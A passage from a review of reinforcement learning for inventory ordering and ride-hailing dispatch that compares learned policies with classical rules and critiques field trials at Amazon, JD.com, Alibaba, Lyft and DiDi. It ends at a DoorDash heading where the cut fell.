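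Including the rescaled rule also changes the conclusion about the other learning methods. From every starting point, SAC (which resembles DDPG but chooses its orders partly at random) and A3C beat the newsvendor rule but lost to the rescaled rule. A paper that omitted the rescaled rule could have reported that all four learning methods beat the classical approach.

The myopic rule, which uses the cash-flow ratio derived earlier, performed worst throughout. The ratio counts only a week's interest as the cost of leftover stock, which is too little for a product that takes months to sell. If this rule had been the only baseline, DirectBackprop would have shown an improvement of at least 40 percent in all three starts.

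### gym-invmgmt and unequal information

Amazon's policies all made decisions for each product separately. The benchmark gym-invmgmt tests whole supply chains, in which one controller sets every order. Barati and Hu use two chains, one with nine sites, including three factories, two distributors and a shop, and the other with five sites in a single line. Demand may be steady, follow a volatile Walmart sales record, or have a trend and seasons, with or without a sudden shock. Unmet demand may be backordered or lost, and in some scenarios stockouts reduce later demand through the goodwill factor. Barati and Hu leave out combinations that make little sense, which leaves 22 scenarios. Each run lasts 30 periods, and every method is tested on the same ten random seeds.

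The next table gives profit as a percentage of the oracle's. "Informed" methods receive the scenario's demand parameters, while "blind" ones estimate demand from the data observed so far.

| Method | Steady demand | Changing demand | Goodwill | All | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming, informed | 97 | 99 | 89 | 95 | 7.68 |
| Stochastic programming, blind | 92 | 61 | 58 | 66 | 10.28 |
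| PPO-Transformer, informed | 74 | 77 | 71 | 75 | 0.23 |
| Residual learning, informed | 87 | 68 | 73 | 73 | 0.22 |
| Echelon base-stock, informed | 88 | 67 | 71 | 72 | 0.05 |
| (s,S), blind | 86 | 51 | 61 | 61 | 0.03 |
| Imitation (DAgger), blind | 95 | 33 | 59 | 53 | 0.27 |
| SAC, informed | −13 | 35 | 73 | 40 | 0.14 |

Each period, stochastic programming samples several possible futures and finds the orders that do best on average across them, allowing for later orders to adapt as demand becomes known. The informed version reached 95 percent of the oracle's profit, 20 percentage points more than the best learned policy, PPO-Transformer. PPO-Transformer is a PPO policy whose network weighs how the sites in the chain relate to one another.

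Much of that lead came from the informed program's access to the true path of average demand, including shocks that haven't happened yet. A firm would have to forecast this path, and a poor forecast would remove part of the advantage. With only past demand to go on, the program fell to 66 percent. Its planning method also mattered. A simpler program with the same access to the true demand path reached only 58 percent because it planned for a single average future and did not hedge against the others.

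The classical rules also improve when given the demand parameters. The (s,S) rule rises from 61 to 71 percent, newsvendor from 56 to 70, and echelon base-stock from 58 to 72. When all methods have the parameters, the best learned policy leads the best simple rule by less than three points. Residual learning, a hybrid in which PPO learns a correction to a base-stock rule, leads it by less than one. Without the parameters, the hybrid drops to 58 percent, below the 61 percent that the (s,S) rule reaches without them.

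PPO-Transformer and echelon base-stock nearly tie on average, but their results differ by scenario. PPO-Transformer does ten points better when demand changes, echelon base-stock does fourteen points better when demand is steady, and the two perform equally in the goodwill scenarios. A firm whose products mostly have steady demand would have little reason to choose PPO-Transformer.

Imitation learning depends even more on the type of demand. DAgger trains a network to copy an expert's decisions, including in states that the network itself reaches. It earned 95 percent of the oracle's profit under steady demand and 33 percent under changing demand. The blind (s,S) rule fell too, from 86 to 51, but a policy that had looked better than every simple rule on steady demand finished well behind them. (The benchmark also had a small language model choose the parameters of an ordering rule. It reached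 60 percent, but with only 1.5 billion parameters it says little about what current language models could do.)

Once trained, the learned policies need less computing time than the informed program. The program took about a quarter of a second per period, and PPO-Transformer took less than a hundredth of a second. On one machine, a million decisions would take about 71 hours with the program, about two hours with the network and about half an hour with the echelon rule. The program is still feasible for weekly orders, since a hundred machines would finish in under an hour.

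These timings exclude training time, which Barati and Hu lack the logs to estimate for some of their networks. But the benchmark also puts the learned policies at a disadvantage, because each had to handle all the demand conditions for its supply chain with a single set of parameters, while stochastic programming solved a new problem every period.

Chance may account for some of the smaller gaps. Barati and Hu trained many of the networks only once per supply chain, so the ten seeds capture variation in demand but not in training. Variation in training can be large: SAC's informed version did 20 points worse than its blind version, mainly because training went badly on the five-site chain. PPO-Transformer's three-point lead could disappear in a second training run.

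### Regime-switching demand and a fixed target

*Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand* (Haines and Baisa, 2026) reports a test in which learned policies beat classical rules by a wide margin. Demand for a single product alternates between quiet periods, averaging 5 units a day, and busy periods, averaging 25. The chance of a switch is 3 percent per day, so a period lasts about 33 days on average. The policies see recent demand but aren't told which kind of period they are in. Unmet demand is lost.

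The study trained two PPO policies. The plain network takes the current stock, the orders on the way and the last five days of demand as input. The recurrent network, a long short-term memory (LSTM), also carries an internal summary forward from day to day. A grid search found the best (s,S) rule for each lead time. The table shows the average total reward over runs of 5,000 days.

| Lead time (days) | Recurrent policy | Plain policy | Tuned (s,S) | s and S |
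|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,738 | 1,724 | 1,625 | 15, 30 |
| 3 | 1,185 | 1,004 | 771 | 85, 95 |
| 6 | 777 | 431 | 137 | 140, 150 |
| 10 | 329 | 151 | −201 | 65, 75 |

The recurrent policy had the highest reward at every lead time, though its advantage over the plain policy at a lead time of zero was not statistically significant. Some of its reward came from serving fewer customers. At a lead time of six days, it met 84 percent of demand, the lowest share of the three, while holding about half as much stock as the (s,S) rule. At ten days, it met 74 percent and the plain policy met 76 percent. In this test, holding a unit costs 0.30 per day and losing a sale costs a penalty of 1.00 plus the margin, so holding stock through a quiet period soon costs more than running out. A shop with loyal customers to protect might set those costs differently and get a different policy.

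The last row of the table looks odd because the order-up-to level, which rises with the lead time in the earlier rows as it should, falls from 150 to 75 at ten days, although average demand over ten days is 150 units. Every unit spends ten days on order, so delivering an average of 15 units a day would require 150 units on order. This rule keeps stock and outstanding orders together at about 75, so deliveries can average at most about 7.5 units a day, half of mean demand. In busy periods, the rule can serve only about 30 percent of customers.

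Judging by the published costs, the grid search appears to have worked correctly. With a target of 75, the rule loses roughly 6 a day in busy periods and earns roughly 2 in quiet ones, which averages to a loss of about 2 a day and matches the reported reward. With a target of 150, it would earn about 14 a day in busy periods but lose about 21 in quiet ones, because about 95 unsold units would sit in the warehouse. That averages to a larger loss, about 3.5 a day. No single target suits both periods, because covering average demand until the next order can arrive takes 55 units in quiet periods and 275 in busy ones.

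A competent planner would switch between two targets. Haines and Baisa call this rule a useful extension but did not test it. With these averages, a single day of demand is nearly enough to identify the current regime, although Haines and Baisa say that even five days can't do so reliably. Demand exceeds 12 units on only about 0.2 percent of quiet days and stays at or below 12 on only about 0.3 percent of busy days. A rule that used the high target whenever yesterday's demand was above 12 would rarely misjudge the regime, at least where the planner can observe unmet demand, as these policies do.

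The experiment shows that an adaptive policy beats a fixed one when demand varies fivefold, but not that the adaptive policy has to be a neural network. The comparison between the two networks is provisional, because Haines and Baisa trained each one only once per lead time, and several runs were still improving when training stopped. The plain network at the ten-day lead time, where the recurrent network had its largest relative lead, was the furthest from finished.

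### Where a learned policy has room to help

A learned policy can reduce costs by at most the gap between the best available rule and the optimum, and this gap varies widely between problems. Temizöz and colleagues measured it on small cases with a known optimum.

| Problem | Best simple rule, above optimum | Learned policy, above optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Perishable goods | 4.1% | 0.03% |
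| Random lead times | 7.1% | 0.1% |

For perishables, the saving depends on which units customers take. If everyone takes the oldest unit first, the learned policy costs 6.8 percent less than base-stock, and the best specialised rule costs 3.7 percent less than base-stock. If everyone takes the freshest, old units stay on the shelf until they expire, and the savings over base-stock are 12.4 and 6.6 percent. Researchers have developed few rules for random lead times, where a later order can arrive before an earlier one.

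In all these tests, the planner knows the demand distribution, which never changes. The quantities are also small, with average demand of four or five units in the lost-sales and perishables cases, so trying every possible order size is practical. A product that sells thousands of units would need a coarser set of order sizes.

Learned policies are also promising for supply networks, because classical results cover few of them. The savings of 9 and 12 percent over fixed targets probably overstate what learning adds, but Helm and colleagues also found large savings over a well-tuned echelon policy when capacity was tight.

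For a single product with steady demand and customers who wait when stock runs out, a learned policy cannot beat a base-stock policy, which is already optimal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks*, trained policies came within an average of 0.03 percent of the optimum over 24 cases, but a planner can compute the same target directly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, similarly reports that in simulations from several fields, exact dynamic programming generally matches or beats learning from samples where it is feasible. When demand is steady but unmet demand is lost, a learned policy could save about 1 percent over a capped base-stock policy, which may not cover the cost of engineers to maintain a neural network.

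Learned and classical methods are hardest to compare when demand changes, because the result depends on how well the classical method forecasts. In gym-invmgmt, PPO-Transformer beat the echelon rule by ten points. Both methods received the demand parameters, so this is evidence for learning, though it comes from few training runs. Informed stochastic programming beat both by more than 20 points. A firm with good forecasts and only a few hundred products might therefore do better to work on optimisation than to train a policy. The case for a network is stronger with a million products, because the effort of training one policy is spread over all of them and nobody has time to work out which rule suits each one.

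## Trials with real orders at Amazon, JD.com and Alibaba

At Amazon, learned policies have gained much less with real orders than in simulation. In the company's simulator, a policy trained with realistic deliveries earned 17.8 percent more than a base-stock policy. When Amazon let policies of this type place real orders, they earned 3.5 percent more than its existing system in one trial and 2.7 percent more in another. The difference is probably due partly to errors in the simulator and partly to a tougher comparison, since Amazon's existing system was more refined than the base-stock policy.

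*ORPR* reports that a learned policy at JD.com improved turnover time more in a trial than in simulation. It shortened turnover by 5.27 days in the trial and 1.73 days in simulation, though the trial's design may have inflated the trial result.

To measure a gain, a company has to estimate how the same products would have done under the old system. Amazon randomly assigned products to the old or new system. JD.com looked for similar products to serve as controls. Alibaba used a before-and-after comparison in its pilot and a simulation in its rollout.

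### Amazon's randomised trials

In the first trial, Madeka and colleagues randomly divided 10,000 products into two groups for 26 weeks. DirectBackprop chose the order quantities for one group, and Amazon's production system, a newsvendor policy, for the other. Randomly assigning this many products makes the groups similar on average, even in unmeasured ways. The learned policy held 12 percent less stock, plus or minus 6, with no statistically detectable difference in revenue.

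A fall in revenue too small for the trial to detect could still cancel the savings from holding less stock. Suppose a retailer holds stock worth 10 percent of its annual sales and pays 10 percent a year for capital. Cutting stock by 12 percent then saves 0.12 percent of annual sales. If the retailer's margin is 20 percent, a 0.6 percent fall in sales costs the same amount. Madeka and colleagues don't give a margin of error for revenue, but if it was anything like the 6 points for stock, the trial could not have detected such a fall.

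Andaz and colleagues later reported this trial again, together with two others that lasted several months and covered thousands of products. The second and third trials used policies trained with the more realistic delivery model. All the percentages in the table are statistically significant.

| Change relative to the existing system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Not detectable | +3.5% | +2.7% |
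| Stock | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Order quantity | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not detectable |
| Sales | Not detectable | +3.4% | +1.8% |

The estimate for stock in Amazon's first trial is now 15.2 percent instead of 12, which is within the original margin of error. That trial reduced stock but had no detectable effect on reward. In the two later trials, the learned policies raised reward by selling more, but they also raised stock. Amazon's results therefore don't support a general claim that reinforcement learning reduces inventory.

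In the first trial, the policy ordered 31 percent more units but held less stock and sold about the same amount. Apart from returns and removals, goods that arrive are either sold or left in stock, so many of the extra units must never have arrived. The policy had trained in a simulator where suppliers always deliver in full, which may explain the extra orders. If it ordered 100 units and the supplier sent 70, stock would be short and the policy would order again. In the second trial, orders fell while stock and sales rose, so suppliers apparently delivered a larger share of what Amazon ordered.

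The second trial also doesn't show whether a simpler change would have worked, since a base-stock policy with higher targets would hold more stock and probably sell more too. The third trial is more informative because Andaz and colleagues chose a policy that their simulator predicted would hold about as much stock as the existing system. It held slightly more, and reward rose by 2.7 percent. But neither trial included a base-stock policy retuned to maximise the same reward, so the results show that learned policies can beat Amazon's existing system but not whether they can beat the best base-stock policy.

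Amazon has since run larger randomised deployments, including the one with about 20,000 products that Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues used to check its simulator.

### JD.com's supervised system

JD.com has tested two kinds of learned ordering policy. The older one used supervised learning, in which a network learns to copy correct answers, rather than reinforcement learning. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues (2023) computed in hindsight the best quantity for each past order and trained a network on the results. The network did not learn by trying out orders and observing what happened.

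The field test of this system ran for about a month in spring 2020 and covered 1,052 SKUs. Total inventory cost was about 40 percent lower than for matched products under JD.com's existing system. The company's marketing and retail teams had volunteered the test products, which may therefore have differed from the controls in ways the matching did not account for. Still, the reported saving is larger than any from the reinforcement learning trials, which suggests that a company can gain a lot by replacing an old system with a supervised network.

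This older approach is also the one JD.com has described as part of its main operations. In *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2024) report that the company sells more than 10 million SKUs, has a stockout rate below 3 percent, and holds enough stock for 31.5 days. They credit billions of dollars in extra revenue and tens of millions in cost savings to a group of projects that includes the ordering system, a system for handling disruptions, and one that helps manufacturers design products. These totals therefore don't measure what the ordering network contributed.

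### Thirty days of snacks

JD.com's reinforcement learning trial was far smaller. From 1 to 30 September 2025, the policy described in *ORPR* managed 331 SKUs of meat snacks, cakes and pastries, and egg snacks, about 0.003 percent of the company's range. JD.com stocked them in several distribution centres, which gave 3,899 combinations of product and location. It compared the policy with its existing algorithm, which forecasts demand and then optimises orders to meet targets for each category.

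JD.com's managers chose the treated products instead of assigning products at random. They preferred products with a high automation rate, meaning that staff usually accepted the algorithm's orders unchanged. The researchers then selected controls by propensity score matching. They used demand and turnover to estimate each product's probability of being in the treated group, and for each treated product they looked for an untreated one in the same category with a similar probability.

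Matching can balance only the characteristics included in the score, which did not include the automation rate. If staff changed more of the control group's orders, the trial partly compared an algorithm working alone with one whose orders people adjusted. The treated products may also have been easier to manage, which could be why staff had left them to the algorithm.

JD.com's existing algorithm managed both groups the previous September, and figures from that month suggest that the groups already differed. The table's second column subtracts those differences.

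| Measure | Treated against control, September 2025 | After adjusting for September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover time | −5.27 days | −4.07 days |
| In-stock rate | +2.29 points | +0.47 points |
| Holding cost | −29.95% | About −15% |

Over the year, holding cost rose by 22.05 percent in the control group and 3.7 percent in the treated group. *ORPR* subtracts one from the other and reports a relative reduction of 18.35 percent. It is more accurate to divide 1.037 by 1.2205, which gives about 0.85, so the treated group's cost was 15 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as the control group's. These numbers also imply that the treated products already cost about 18 percent less to hold than the controls in September 2024. Half of the headline saving therefore predates the new policy, as does about four-fifths of the improvement in the in-stock rate.

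A month is also too short to judge an ordering policy, because the retailer starts with stock ordered under the old policy. Suppose a product starts with 30 days of stock and the new policy never orders anything. Stock then averages about 15 days of sales over the month and doesn't run out until the end, so the policy appears to have halved turnover time without causing a stockout. JD.com's policy did place orders, and snacks may sell faster than the company's average product, but the result still reflects both the running down of old stock and the stock level that the new policy would maintain.

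The dates make this worse, because the trial ended the day before China's National Day holiday and six days before the 2025 Mid-Autumn Festival, when people give pastries as gifts. In 2024, the festival fell on 17 September. Retailers would have been selling festival stock in September 2024 and building it up in September 2025, which may explain some of the 22 percent rise in the control group's holding cost. If the treated group contained fewer festival products, its smaller rise would have little to do with the policy. And if the policy understocked for the holidays, the resulting stockouts would have come after the trial. There is some reason to check this, since reinforcement learning had made the policy slightly too cautious in JD.com's simulation of a major promotion.

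*ORPR* does not report the cost of lost sales for the trial, because JD.com could not observe how much customers would have bought when a product was out of stock. The 30 percent reduction is in holding cost alone. The higher in-stock rate suggests that lost sales did not rise, but it counts days in stock rather than customers.

### Alibaba's algorithms against human buyers

Alibaba began using reinforcement learning for part of its product range in 2020. At that time, algorithms recommended orders, which human buyers could ignore. In *AI vs. Human Buyers*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested a system in which the algorithm's order was final, so the trial compared the algorithm itself with human judgment. Three of the four authors worked at Alibaba.

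The tests started in April 2020 at the Shanghai branch of Freshippo, Alibaba's supermarket chain, and continued on the Tmall platform from August 2020 to November 2021, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. Liu and colleagues report that the algorithms had lower out-of-stock rates than the buyers and kept less stock. During COVID-19 lockdowns, buyers placed larger orders and still ran out more often.

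This can happen when a large order strains the supplier. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gave the example of an order twice the normal size that takes 30 percent longer to arrive and comes 20 percent short. Suppose a product sells 10 units a day, has 100 units in stock, and normally arrives ten days after the order. An order for the usual 100 units arrives just as the old stock runs out. If the buyer panics and orders 200, 160 units arrive after 13 days, so the shelf is empty for three days and then holds far more than usual. The later version of Alibaba's algorithm learned how suppliers respond to large orders and could avoid this mistake.

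The comparison is fair only if the algorithms and the buyers managed similar products, because some products, such as toilet paper in a lockdown, are more likely to sell out whoever orders them. Chicago Booth reports that the algorithms were best suited to slow-moving products, which take up a lot of a buyer's time relative to their sales. By the end of the study, algorithms ordered more than half of Tmall's products, including all the slow-moving ones, and buyers had 70 percent fewer products to manage. Buyers remained important for products with frequent promotions and for getting information that suppliers would share only in conversation.

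For goods with sales of 10 million dollars a day, the researchers estimated that the first version of the algorithm could add 19 million dollars a year to profit, about 0.5 percent of annual sales, and the later version 31 million, about 0.85 percent. These are estimates, not measured profits, and they compare the algorithms with human buyers. A conventional formula that ordered automatically might have captured part of the gain, particularly for slow-moving products that buyers had little time to study.

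### The July 2024 pilot and difference-in-differences

Alibaba's newer policy, DeepStock, replaced the separate models for different product groups with a single model. Xie and colleagues report four results from its staged introduction, but the comparison changed between stages.

| Period | Products | Compared with | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of international products | Other international products, before and after | −9.53 days | −0.83 points |
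| April 2025 | All international products | Simulation of the old system | −1 day | No clear change |
| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old system | −2 days | No clear change |
| July–August 2025 | International products | Same months of 2024 | −20% | Not noticeably worse |

The first result is a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one:

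effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Alibaba has not published the four averages behind its figure, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose average turnover time fell from 60 days to 48.47 for the pilot products, a change of −11.53, and from 40 days to 38 for the other products, a change of −2. The estimated effect is −11.53 − (−2), or −9.53 days. The groups may start at different levels because the method compares only changes. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a strong month for imports.

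The method assumes that the pilot products would have changed by the same amount as the others if Alibaba had kept the old policy. This is doubtful because the company picked products with inventory problems. A product may have 60 days of stock because of one bad order, and that excess sells off over time under almost any policy, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose turnover time for the pilot products would have fallen by 6 days under the old policy. Then the new policy's true effect in the example is −11.53 − (−6), or −5.53 days, and the remaining 4 days of the estimate come from choosing products when their inventory problems were at their worst.

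Alibaba could have reduced the problem by listing the troubled products and giving the new policy to a random half of them. Comparing several earlier months would also have shown whether the two groups usually moved together. The pilot is evidence that the policy can help with badly managed products, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the result doesn't apply to ordinary products. Xie and colleagues disclose the selection and note that the later gains were smaller.

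### The rollout and its simulated comparison

In April 2025, Alibaba extended the policy to all its international products and most domestic ones, so few products remained for comparison. Alibaba therefore simulated how the old system would have performed that month, using the actual delivery times and intervals between orders. This is better than a comparison with an earlier month because both systems face the same conditions. But only the new policy's results come from real warehouses, so any error in the simulation appears as an effect of the policy.

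If turnover time is 30 days and the simulator overstates stock by just 5 percent, the new policy will seem to save 1.5 days when it saves nothing. Amazon's simulator matched real stock levels only roughly, even with weekly corrections. Simulating the new policy for the same month would help check the simulator against the policy's real performance, but Xie and colleagues do not report doing this.

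The old systems also varied by product. For international products, Alibaba had used an elaborate search for the best order. For domestic products, it had used a simpler, faster search because there were so many. This simpler search is partly why the new policy gained more on domestic products. For some products, the old system was already a form of reinforcement learning. The results therefore compare DeepStock with a mixture of earlier systems and don't isolate the advantage of reinforcement learning over classical rules.

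Turnover time for international products fell by 0.82 to 1.36 days, with no steady pattern from fast to slow sellers. For domestic products, it fell much more among fast sellers than among slow ones, so the simple average of 2 days understates how much total stock fell.

Alibaba estimates that the policy reduced stock by 350 million RMB, or 7 percent of an assumed average of 5 billion RMB. It estimates that this saves about 13.3 million RMB a year in capital costs, which implies an interest rate of 3.8 percent. Columbia Business School converts these amounts to about 50 million dollars and 1.8 million dollars a year, respectively.

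The annual saving is modest, at about 13 RMB for each of the more than one million combinations of product and warehouse that the system makes decisions for. It might pay for a small engineering team. The estimate leaves out savings from cheaper storage and fewer clearance sales, as well as computing and staff costs. A single model is also easier to maintain than many separate ones, so the main financial benefit may come from less engineering work, but Alibaba has not estimated how much that saves.

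The comparison between the summers of 2024 and 2025 has no control group. Turnover time for international products fell by 20 percent, but demand, suppliers and the product range could all have changed in a year. The April estimate suggests that the policy accounts for only part of the fall. If turnover time had been 40 days, a 20 percent fall would be 8 days, while the estimated effect in April was 1 day. The April estimate may understate the eventual effect, because the policy had only just taken over existing stock. Xie and colleagues use the summer figures mainly as evidence that performance remained stable after retraining, which is a more reasonable use.

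The evaluation uses July and August because Tmall has no major promotions then. This makes the two years easier to compare, but the result gives little information about Singles' Day in November, when an ordering mistake would be most expensive. Alibaba completed the deployment in October 2025, with the policy managing more than 100,000 SKUs in about 20 main warehouses.

### When treated products affect the controls

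All the trials that compare groups of products assume that the new policy doesn't affect the control group. Eisenach and colleagues note that hundreds or thousands of products may share the same capacity, so this assumption can fail. If the learned policy's orders crowd the unloading docks, deliveries for the control group also arrive late, and the learned policy looks better partly because it has made the old one's results worse. This advantage disappears once the company extends the policy to every product. If the learned policy instead orders less and frees up dock space, the control products also arrive sooner, and the trial underestimates the benefit.

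Customers can also link the two groups by switching between products. Suppose each group sells 1,000 units a week, and 20 customers switch to a treated product because the control product they wanted is out of stock. The treated group then sells 1,020 units and the control group 980, a gap of about 4 percent, although the retailer's total sales haven't changed. This gap is larger than the sales gains in Amazon's later trials.

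This is probably a minor problem at Amazon, where a few thousand randomly chosen products are a tiny part of the range and few of them are close substitutes. It may be more serious at JD.com, where each treated snack was matched with a similar snack in the same category. Matching makes the groups more comparable, but it also selects the products customers are most likely to buy instead.

A company could avoid much of the interference by assigning each warehouse or region to a single policy. It could also switch all products between the two policies on a schedule. Rawat lists this design, called a switchback experiment, among the tools of production systems. Switching works poorly for inventory unless each period is long, since stock bought under one policy can remain on the shelf for weeks under the other. Alibaba has only about 20 main warehouses, so if it assigned policies by warehouse,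 chance differences between warehouses would make an effect of one or two days hard to detect.

### Mixed results and missing failures

The company trials give a more favourable picture than the wider literature. In *AI in Inventory Management*, Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2025) conclude that deep reinforcement learning for inventory has so far had "mixed results" in practice, though they still consider it promising. Gijsbrechts and Boute also led the 2018 tests in which A3C lost to capped base-stock rules. Xie and colleagues, who report Alibaba's success, agree that results have been mixed. They blame orders that are hard to interpret and the amount of tuning that training requires. Columbia Business School reports that many such systems fail in practice.

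These general statements are hard to check because few published accounts of failures name the company involved. A company that abandons a pilot has little reason to write a paper about it, and a software supplier has even less. The best-documented setback is Alibaba's earlier system, which worked well enough to keep but needed too many specialists to cover the full range. Amazon's first trial was also a partial failure, because the policy reduced stock without a detectable increase in the reward it was trained to maximise.

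Published successes are difficult to check too. Employees of the companies wrote or co-wrote all the trial reports, and commercial secrecy limits what they can include. *ORPR* replaces the turnover time with the letter X, so readers learn that it fell by 5.27 days but not from what level. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they and others leave out many implementation details for the same reason. This doesn't mean the results are wrong. Amazon reported the lack of a reward gain, and JD.com published the adjustment that halved its saving. But no outside group has been able to repeat the analyses with the original data.

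Rawat proposes that such reports should document what the learned policy controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards and fallbacks it had, and how the company measured its effect. Alibaba's report covers the first and last fairly completely, but it does not describe the fallback if the policy starts placing bad orders. That omission matters more than it would in many other applications because Alibaba's policy chooses the order quantity directly. Rawat finds that deployed reinforcement learning usually adjusts a small part of an existing system, as at Meta, where it tunes the settings of a conventional program that bids for advertising.

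Nearly all the detailed evidence also comes from large online retailers. The Freshippo test involved a supermarket chain, but the chain had Alibaba's data and engineers. Researchers have modelled production at ASML and the supply of a perishable drug sold by Bristol Myers Squibb, but this doesn't show that either company lets a learned policy place its orders. The retailers' results may not apply to a hospital or a small manufacturer. A hospital pharmacy with 2,000 drugs has much less data than Alibaba, and a missing drug can harm a patient.

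## Dispatching, routing and container movement

A ride-hailing or delivery company assigns vehicles to jobs every few seconds, and each assignment changes where a vehicle will next be free. The best-documented live uses of reinforcement learning for this task are at the ride-hailing companies Lyft and DiDi and the meal-delivery company DoorDash. Comparable published trials with parcels or freight are hard to find. Research on route planning, shipping containers and warehouse robots has mostly been done in simulation.

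### Pairing drivers with jobs

The nearest driver is not always the right one to send. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, give an example from Lyft with two drivers and two riders. The pickup times, in minutes, are:

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 3 | 10 |
| Driver B | 2 | 5 |

In an example with two drivers and two riders, Driver B is closest to Rider 1. Sending B to Rider 1 leaves A with a ten-minute drive to Rider 2, so the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 takes 8 minutes. Lyft therefore waits a few seconds, collects all open requests and free drivers, and matches them as a batch. A program gives every possible match a weight and picks the set of matches with the highest total weight, using each driver and rider at most once. Standard algorithms solve this problem exactly.

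Reinforcement learning supplies the weights. Lyft models each driver as an agent in an MDP whose state is a place and time, together with local supply and demand. The value of a state is what a free driver there can expect to earn over the following hours. Leaving out discounting and cancellations, the weight of a trip is

weight = fare + value at the destination − value at the driver's current position

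Suppose one driver is free in a spot where a free driver can expect to earn 25 dollars, and two riders are equally close. One wants a 15-dollar trip to a suburb where a free driver can expect to earn 20 dollars. The other wants a 12-dollar trip to an airport that is short of drivers, where a free driver can expect to earn 30 dollars. The weights are 15 + 20 − 25 = 10 and 12 + 30 − 25 = 17, so the driver gets the airport trip despite its lower fare.

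The learned values matter mainly when some drivers or riders go unmatched. If every driver and rider has a match, as in the table, the fares and values add up to the same total however the program pairs them. The best pairing then depends on pickup times, because a long pickup delays the earnings and makes a cancellation more likely. When there are too few drivers or riders, the values determine which riders wait or which drivers stay free.

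After the trip, the program uses the same number to correct its estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the driver's starting point rises from $25 to $25 + 0.1 × $17 = $26.70. Lyft's system makes such corrections continuously from live trips. When drivers became scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, its estimates rose above those of the previous week and later fell back.

### Switchback experiments

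If a company gave half of its riders the new dispatch policy and half the old one, the two groups would affect each other because they draw on the same drivers. Lyft and others therefore use switchback experiments, in which a whole city alternates between the two policies. In a simplified version of Lyft's design, a random draw decides which policy runs in the first hour, and the policies then alternate every hour. They run in the opposite order the following week, so each policy covers every hour of the week once.

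The main difficulty is carryover. When the policy switches, the drivers are still where the previous policy left them. Most of Lyft's measures took two to three hours to settle, so the company needed to run each policy for more than four hours at a time. It also discarded the data from just before and after each switch.

Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculate how much carryover lengthens an experiment. In a standard switchback, the error shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes eight times as long, compared with four times as long without carryover. Discarding the data collected just after each switch avoids most of this extra time. But longer periods between switches also mean fewer switches, and precision depends on the number of assignments, according to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*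 (2020).

The method also requires outcomes that appear quickly. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes short switching periods as impractical when results take days to appear. This would rule out most such tests in container shipping and long-haul freight, and may be one reason live evidence is scarce in those industries.

### Live results in ride-hailing

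DiDi's newest system decides when to offer a trip to a driver. Waiting may allow a closer driver to become free, but waiting too long loses the passenger. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses each action without planning later ones. The bandit assigns every possible driver-passenger pair to a tier, which sets the delay. The reward comes from a model trained to give higher scores to matches that led to completed trips than to similar matches that did not. The control was DiDi's previous learned policy, which used a reward that engineers had written by hand.

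*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced more of the pipeline with a network that reads a whole batch of requests and drivers and produces the matches one after another. The network learned by imitating pairs that had led to completed trips, which is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

The older system in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) is closest to Lyft's. It matched drivers every two seconds and updated their values every ten. Early in the day, when it had data from only a few trips, it gave more weight to fares and less to the learned values.

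| DiDi test | Size | Switching interval | Completion rate | Driver income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 cities, 28 days | 30 minutes | +0.57% | +0.64% |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 cities, 14 days | 1 hour | +3.86% | +2.99% |
| Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues | 5 cities, 2 weeks | 3 hours | +0.42% | +1.34% |

All three intervals are shorter than the four hours that Lyft needed, though a policy that only delays offers may settle faster than one that spreads drivers across a city. Carryover could bias these results in either direction. The test understates the gain if the new policy leaves drivers in good positions, because the old policy benefits from them in the next period. It overstates the gain if the new policy completes more trips by using up free drivers, because the old policy then starts with a shortage.

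In the only city with both a simulated and a live test, GenMatch raised the completion rate by 1.17 percent in simulation and 5.37 percent live. Carryover or simulator errors may explain part of this difference, but the published results aren't enough to tell which.

The same simulations show that DiDi's standard of comparison has become harder to beat. In 2022, the reinforcement learning dispatcher's simulated completion rate was 1.6 to 5.5 percent higher than that of a rule that minimised pickup distance. In GenMatch's simulations, the same method fell 0.5 to 0.7 percent below DiDi's current production system. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that its dispatcher clearly beat competing methods on DiDi's data. Two years later, that dispatcher beat the production system on completion rate in only one of three simulated cities. GenMatch's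 developers ran these comparisons and had little reason to tune the older methods carefully, but the pattern resembles the one in inventory control, where better simple rules removed much of the apparent advantage of learning.

Lyft ran its switchback test in all its cities for about a month in 2021. The share of requests for which it found no driver fell by 13 percent, and rider cancellations fell by 3 percent. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the policy everywhere that year. Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers gained too, but their results table has no measure of earnings per driver or per hour.

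### Meal delivery at DoorDash

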